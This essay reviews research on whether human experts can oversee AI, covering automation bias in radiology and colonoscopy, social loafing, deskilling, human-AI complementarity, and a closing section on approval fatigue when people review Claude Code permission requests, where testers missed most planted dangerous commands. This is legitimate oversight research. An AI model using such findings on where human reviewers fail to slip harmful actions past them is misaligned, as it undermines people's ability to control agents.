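*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compares how often physicians gave a wrong diagnosis with and without seeing an AI suggest it. The AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still asking questions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for physicians who hadn't seen it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of the errors that doctors seem to take from an AI may therefore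 be ones they would have made anyway, because the cases that mislead the AI mislead people too. If so, overseers may catch a smaller share of an AI's natural errors than of the errors researchers plant in cases people normally find easy.

### How much experience helps

The best-known figures on how experts respond to wrong AI advice come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. They believed a newly developed AI was helping them, but the researchers had simulated it. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

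The first two columns of figures below come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The last column combines them in proportion to the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

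The AI alone would have been right 70% of the time, so inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists made its results worse, and only the very experienced ones roughly matched it. The groups departed from correct suggestions at similar rates, but the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced. They were better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, and not just more willing to override the AI.

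An AI that is wrong on 30% of mammograms performs poorly, and radiologists might treat a real product differently from a simulated one. Assigning BI-RADS categories also involves judgment, which may explain why even very experienced readers gave a "wrong" rating to 18% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct.

A later experiment in the journal *Radiology* examined missed cancers, which are more serious than a wrong category. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them.

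Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. This is the best result for experienced overseers in this section, but it comes from very few people.

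Neither the heart-sound experiment nor the one with Greek teachers found that experience made a significant difference. Years of practice may matter most in a specialty like radiology, where doctors see many similar cases. A doctor can work for decades without getting much better at classifying heart murmurs from recordings.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

The clearest success comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm, such as the child being placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

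It later emerged that a technical fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by entering zeros in place of real values, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken up to December 2017.

Staff paid attention to the tool. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they didn't always follow it. Of the reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, since social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored cases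 for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, although some families in the second group may have needed an investigation for other reasons. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that staff noticed overestimates.

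A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, which isn't the same as a wrong prediction about a child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The errors occurred in a real service and weren't randomly assigned, so staff may have resisted them for reasons the data don't show.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still listen to the caller and look up the family's records, which contained the correct information even when the tool's inputs did not. They think it also helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They say it is an open question whether people who joined later would do as well.

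### What separates the successes from the failures

How often experts catch an AI's errors may depend on whether they are better at the task than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

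When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier experiment, in which the AI was 73% accurate on both. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

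*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, is a more recent example of clinicians working with an AI that is better than they are. The clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a large improvement on working alone. They were much less successful at overseeing the AI. When they rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases. They also abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that they and the AI had initially agreed on, which roughly cancels out the gains from overruling it.

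But being more accurate than the AI isn't enough, and overseers may also need to know where they are more accurate. In the later blocks of the heart-sound experiment, participants working alone were more accurate than the AI, yet its advice still lowered their accuracy. They had heard that it was 96% accurate and had just seen it do well, so they had little reason to think that they were now the better judges.

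People could learn this from feedback, by finding out the right answer after each case. The heart-sound procedure didn't include feedback, and few studies in this area do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included it. In those ten, person and AI together did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the others they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants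 and withheld it from others.

Feedback doesn't always help experts catch an AI's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

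The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At those recovery rates, the false label would lead to about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients in the second group. After seeing all the results, the physicians still rated the drug more effective for the first group (69.5 on a scale from 0 to 100) than for the second (51), though the correct rating was 50 for both.

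In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians again treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often than the others (78% against 37%), and rated the drug at 67.6 for those patients and 47.2 for the others.

The physicians' own decisions limited the evidence they saw. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients sees only about three untreated ones, too few to show what happens without the drug. Recovery was also partly a matter of chance, so no single case could prove a label wrong. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly from noisy or delayed feedback, which is common in medicine.

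Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may also have been reasonable for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease. They recruited participants online and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. Because every patient had an AI label, the experiments can't show whether physicians would have trusted a label from a colleague or a textbook any less.

Access to independent evidence, which De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise, can't fully explain the hotline's success, because the participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording and the Greek teachers could see which answers were right. The kind of output the AI gave may also matter. The heart-sound AI and the suggested mark gave overseers a finished answer to the question they had to decide, whereas the child-welfare score was only one of several things that staff had to weigh, and in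 most cases they still had to reach their own decision. Nobody seems to have tested this difference directly, and it is hard to separate from other differences, such as the hotline staff's responsibility for real children.

The hotline may also look better because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, which is an easier test to pass than catching most of the errors. Staff made up for many of the faulty scores but apparently didn't discover the fault that was producing them.

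## What changes for experts who move from deciding to supervising?

Experts who become supervisors often find the work duller and harder to concentrate on, and it gives them less practice. For example, an examiner who has marked programming exams for ten years might be asked to check an AI's marks instead. She knows the subject as well as before, but she no longer has to decide what each answer deserves, so she has less reason to read it closely.

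The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they can't. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Watching is also difficult, because the operator must judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it to do the job better than the operator could. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely step in.

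Some of the operators Bainbridge described had only seconds to prevent an accident, whereas an examiner can take time to reread an answer, so what she wrote about quick reactions matters little here. Her points about attention, motivation and practice still apply, and researchers have since tested several of them.

### Why checking is hard mental work

Attention fades when very little happens. Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's "vigilance" experiments, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge inferred that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for much longer than half an hour when there is almost nothing to see. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they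 are.

An examiner reading answers has more to do than someone watching a pointer, but the AI errors she is looking for may be just as rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this low-prevalence effect as a problem for baggage screening and for mammography, where only three to five in 1,000 women screened have cancer. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

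This may be partly reasonable. If the AI is rarely wrong, an odd-looking mark is more likely to be correct, so examiners should need more evidence before changing it. But they may also stop looking for errors sooner. Either way, their catch rate will probably fall as the AI improves. The earlier calculation of when review adds more errors than it removes assumed a constant catch rate, so it probably overstated the benefit of reviewing very accurate systems.

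The examiner also sees the AI's mark before she has formed her own view. People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Unlike the wheel's number, an AI's mark is relevant, so the examiner has good reason to consider it. But she can't easily tell whether she agrees with a 6 because of the answer or because she saw the 6 first. Anchoring may explain why the Greek teachers in the previous section stayed so close to the suggested mark.

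Anchoring affects how people judge the evidence, while automation bias also affects how much evidence they look for. When a machine is usually right, people can develop the learned carelessness described earlier. They may then follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of mistake. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had enough information to catch the problem.

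In an eye-tracking experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts (the previous section gave their results on cancers that the AI missed). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the prompts changed where readers looked only when the prompts were wrong. It also describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This result, like the Greek teachers' marks, suggests that trust in AI is only part of the problem.

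Finally, the examiner has to reconstruct a judgment she didn't make. When marking by hand, she would build a picture of the whole set of exams, including which mistakes were common and how she had treated a similar answer an hour before. Bainbridge noted that plant operators kept a similar picture of the current state of the process in their heads, and that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An overseer who sees only finished outputs has to work without this picture or spend time building it.

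Having to check a machine's work can cancel out the machine's benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. How much work checking takes probably depends on the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a doctor can quickly inspect a region that an AI has marked on a scan, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

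### Less effort when someone has already looked

Bainbridge called the job of a supervisor who can't keep up the relevant skills "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators may have wanted to be sure they could still take over. Skill is also a source of status, and she observed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of the status they used to have.

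Doctors may feel a similar loss. In *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) fear that stethoscopes with AI that interprets heart and lung sounds will make listening to a patient's chest less challenging and inspiring, and that doctors will do it with less engagement and confidence. The article is an essay by senior academics and does not measure motivation.

An overseer may also try less hard because a person or an AI has already done the work. Psychologists use the term social loafing for people's tendency to make less effort at a task in a team than alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Loafing is more likely when nobody can see what each person contributed, when a partner performs well, and when the contributions duplicate each other. All three conditions can apply to someone who checks a good AI. If she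 reads an answer carefully and finds that the AI's mark was right, nothing shows that she did the work.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board each person examined and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80.

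People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects (66%), while people working alone found 4.2 (85%). Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and how responsible they felt.

Cymek and colleagues suspect that participants were looking without seeing. In an earlier experiment they cite, people working with an automated assistant opened the information that revealed an error, failed to notice the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. If so, an employer can't tell from time spent or pages opened whether an overseer is paying attention, and the overseer may not know either.

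Social loafing could explain this result, but so could the low-prevalence effect, because by the last set of boards, people in the robot group had seen 240 boards without an unmarked defect. The people working alone had found defects throughout, on about a quarter of the boards. They were still doing well after an hour, which suggests that half an hour is not a firm limit when people search actively and regularly find something.

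The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The reported significance level appears to come from a one-sided test, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Cymek and colleagues don't report how often people marked harmless features as defects.

Person and robot together worked well even when the people were less attentive. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, and the person's check reduced that to fewer than two, provided that people left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone missed about a fifth of all defects. The check helped, but less than people's performance when inspecting boards alone would suggest.

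Studies of two human checkers give mixed results. If each of two inspectors finds 70% of defects and they work independently, together they should find 91%. But Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In her own experiments, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still outperformed individuals.

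### Twelve experts check an AI's marking

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people in nearly the same position as the imaginary examiner. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had marked exams in computer science or psychology. Participants received a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 answers. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

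Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they couldn't finish, and they later judged the approach inefficient. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary pile of exams that they fell back on old habits. Another said it was hard to concentrate on overseeing a system without knowing much about it.

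On reflection, participants preferred to check only some answers. They proposed checking unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, or the answers of students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some also discussed choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the job more pleasant but wouldn't necessarily find more errors.

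Participants said they felt frustrated, stressed, bored or useless. One concentrated on answers the AI had given full marks. This seemed efficient, but it felt bad because corrections could only lower a student's grade. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience. If overseers generally find it more rewarding to raise marks than to lower them, they may leave the AI's overly generous marks uncorrected.

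A few participants hoped to save time, and one felt less lonely and more secure because the responsibility was shared.

Faas and colleagues interpret these experiences with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that names five characteristics of good work.

| Characteristic | What it means | What happened in the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and uses different skills | Rechecking simple answers was boring, while odd or ambiguous ones were more engaging |
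| Mastery | People understand their task and know how well they are doing | Participants weren't sure whether to mark or oversee, and didn't know the AI's weaknesses |
| Autonomous | People have control over when and how they work | They could choose their own method but didn't know which decisions were theirs |
| Relational | The work involves contact with others and helps someone | They wanted to discuss strange answers with colleagues and give students feedback |
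| Tolerable | The demands are manageable and don't conflict | They felt responsible for every mark but couldn't check them all |

The model helps explain why freedom didn't make participants happier. They had plenty of choice about how to check the answers, but without a clear role, this mostly left them uncertain. When groups designed their own screens for the task, some removed the button for accepting each mark, and some also removed the option to correct marks directly, because these features drew them back into marking.

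The workshops can't show whether a more satisfying job would make people better overseers, because Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many AI errors participants caught. The participants were aged 20 to 32, had hardly ever used AI for marking, and did the task once. After months in the role, they might have developed better methods or become more bored.

### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting these growths in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its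 introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it.

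The centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani says doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits.

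Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with AI switched on, compared with 28.4% before, although the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues take this to mean that the AI made up for part of the loss it had caused. But heavier workloads, or patients who were less likely to have adenomas, would also lower detection both with and without AI. The study has no data on how long doctors spent searching each patient's bowel, which might have helped settle the question. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so any extra misses were probably mostly less advanced growths.

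A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
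|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval allows for a fall of about five percentage points, which is not far from the Polish result. Their detection rate hadn't risen with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

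The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit better than it would fit a lasting loss of ability. For oversight, a habit could be just as harmful, because an overseer works with the AI every day and has to notice what it misses.

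Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas even improved faster, though they might have improved over three years anyway. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

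People who never learn to work without AI may be a bigger concern than experts who forget how. Bainbridge already worried that automated plants were depending on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Melbye and colleagues raise the same concern about doctors who train with AI stethoscopes, although they note that listening skills were declining before these devices existed. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether this concern is justified, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

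### Can supervision free experts for better work?

Supporters of AI can reply that experts waste much of their time on routine cases, and that supervision lets them concentrate on the hard ones. Breast screening offers good evidence that AI can save time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with standard reading).

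The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence than any of the deskilling studies, and it shows that experts can hand over a lot of work without patients being worse off in the short term. But its radiologists still read mammograms, and the reported results don't cover how they used the saved time or how well they could read without AI afterwards.

Bainbridge disputes the reply, arguing that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Routine answers show the examiner what students typically understood that year and give her a rest between difficult decisions. If she sees only borderline and peculiar answers, she may find the work more interesting, as the workshop participants did, but she will have less to compare those answers with.

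Supervision might also teach new skills, such as recognising where an AI tends to fail. Melbye and colleagues think that doctors could become better listeners by comparing what they hear with the AI's interpretation. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no clear gain once the AI was removed. Seeing the AI's marks apparently didn't teach them much. However, they weren't asked to judge for themselves before comparing, so the trial didn't test the method Melbye and colleagues suggest.

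*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that designers too often treat variation in how people work as a defect, when systems depend on people's ability to adapt. That is a good reason to keep an expert involved if the job lets her use her expertise. A university that uses AI to halve an examiner's marking time could have her spend the time saved deciding borderline cases, writing feedback for students and marking some exams unaided, or it could give her twice as many AI marks to approve.

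## Can people oversee AI that is faster or more accurate than they are?

People can oversee an AI that is more accurate than they are if they have some way to tell which of its outputs are wrong. Otherwise, they get the most accurate results by not changing its outputs. A fast AI does more than people have time to check, and those who try to check everything soon stop looking carefully.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

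Take a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, as in the DocBot example. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about a scan that the AI gets wrong than about any other. Out of 1,000 scans, the results would be:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
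| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 260 scans (26%), and the AI is right about 180 of those (69%). A doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement is back to 80% accuracy, and one who never overrides it gets 90%. A doctor who overrode the AI in exactly the 80 cases where it is wrong and the doctor is right would get 98%.

The doctor could therefore add up to eight percentage points of accuracy, but disagreement alone doesn't justify overriding the AI. In a task with two answers, overriding improves accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half of the overrides, and here the doctor is right in only 31% of disagreements. The doctor needs a further cue that, among disagreements, is more than 2.25 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right (180 divided by 80).

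Suppose the AI does badly on blurred scans, which make up 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. A doctor who overrides it only on blurred scans corrects 48 errors and adds 18, which raises accuracy to 93%. This calculation applies the earlier net-gain formula to disagreements.

People and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which limits how much combining their judgments can improve accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, such as whether a chatbot was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the raters would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of items, but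 the actual share was 12.7%. Using the raters' answers on exactly those items and Sonnet's on the rest would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with about 87% if the errors had been independent.

The correlation between human and model errors in that study was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were that correlated, the two would disagree about only 16% of scans, and the AI would be right in 81% of those disagreements. Even choosing the right answer in every disagreement would give only 93% accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together can outperform either alone.

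Doctors may not allow for this overlap. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. They also gave it too little weight.

### Why people override a better AI too often

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of the rule about overrides. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person intervenes only when they disagree with it, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

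They then examined seven sets of data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. Overrides were right more often than wrong in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and between 39% and 49% of overrides were right. (Researchers had simulated the AI in all four.)

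Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their data seem to show the opposite problem, because the clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In those four datasets, they kept their initial diagnosis 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and still kept it 59% to 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

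In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people helped by a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone, in tasks from medical diagnosis to baggage screening. It cites *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, 2025) and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In-Mind's article about DocBot also cites the paper by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that people have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI improves.

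The article on humans in the loop suggests three reasons why people make a good AI's results worse. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something, so simply approving the AI's answer feels wrong. They underestimate the AI even after seeing figures on its accuracy. They also trust human judgment more than a machine's, and may reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a person.

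*The effect of known decision support reliability* describes an experiment that supports the idea that people underrate a good but imperfect aid. Participants who were told that a decision aid was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Those who were told that it was 90% or 80% reliable, or were told nothing about its reliability, made decisions that were less accurate than the aid's suggestions.

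A general preference for human advice has less support. The Greek teachers described earlier corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The wish to contribute sounds plausible, particularly for someone whose job is to oversee, but In-Mind cites no experiment that tests it.

### Where useful cues come from

The best cues that an AI is wrong probably come from information it doesn't have. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Even if the formula predicts better than any human judge, someone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. The child-welfare hotline staff had this kind of advantage because they could look up a family's records. The danger is that people too often override the AI because of special circumstances that don't matter.

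Some errors are easier to recognise than to avoid. A doctor who couldn't devise as good a treatment plan as an AI may still notice that the AI's plan includes a drug the patient is allergic to. Shi and colleagues suggest that overseers of very capable AI may need evidence, tests or smaller subtasks that let them check answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

People can also use the AI's confidence to judge when to rely on it, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better an AI's confidence separated them, the more often people working with it outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided judgment.

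Current language models give weaker signals of when they are wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used confidence scores to choose between the answers of online participants and those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. This raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

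Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which both people and models often fail, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Most raters in these two studies were not experts in the tasks, and specialists might have better cues.

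Help from an AI can also make people worse at noticing its errors. In one version of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short rationale for each. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 62.5% without this help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by about seven percentage points on those Sonnet got right. Raters with this help also recognised 81.2% of unsafe agent plans, compared with 89.7% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the changes.

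### More actions than anyone can review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, without a person directing each one. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and someone reviews each action for 30 seconds. The reviews would take almost 17 hours. One person working eight hours without a break would have about 14 seconds per action, roughly what the exam markers in the previous section had per answer.

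Even 30 seconds may not be enough to review an action, because a command to delete a folder can be sensible or disastrous depending on what the agent did an hour earlier. The reviewer therefore has to keep track of the agent's plan as well as its current action. The company could hire more reviewers, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work autonomously. It also warns that stop buttons and rollbacks may not work for agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

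Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files, so users had to approve many small actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

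Most permission requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better measure is how often they refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

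An automated classifier, the basis of Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that people approved, while people stopped only six that it allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may see more requests in a session.

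Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so even much more careful users would probably miss many.

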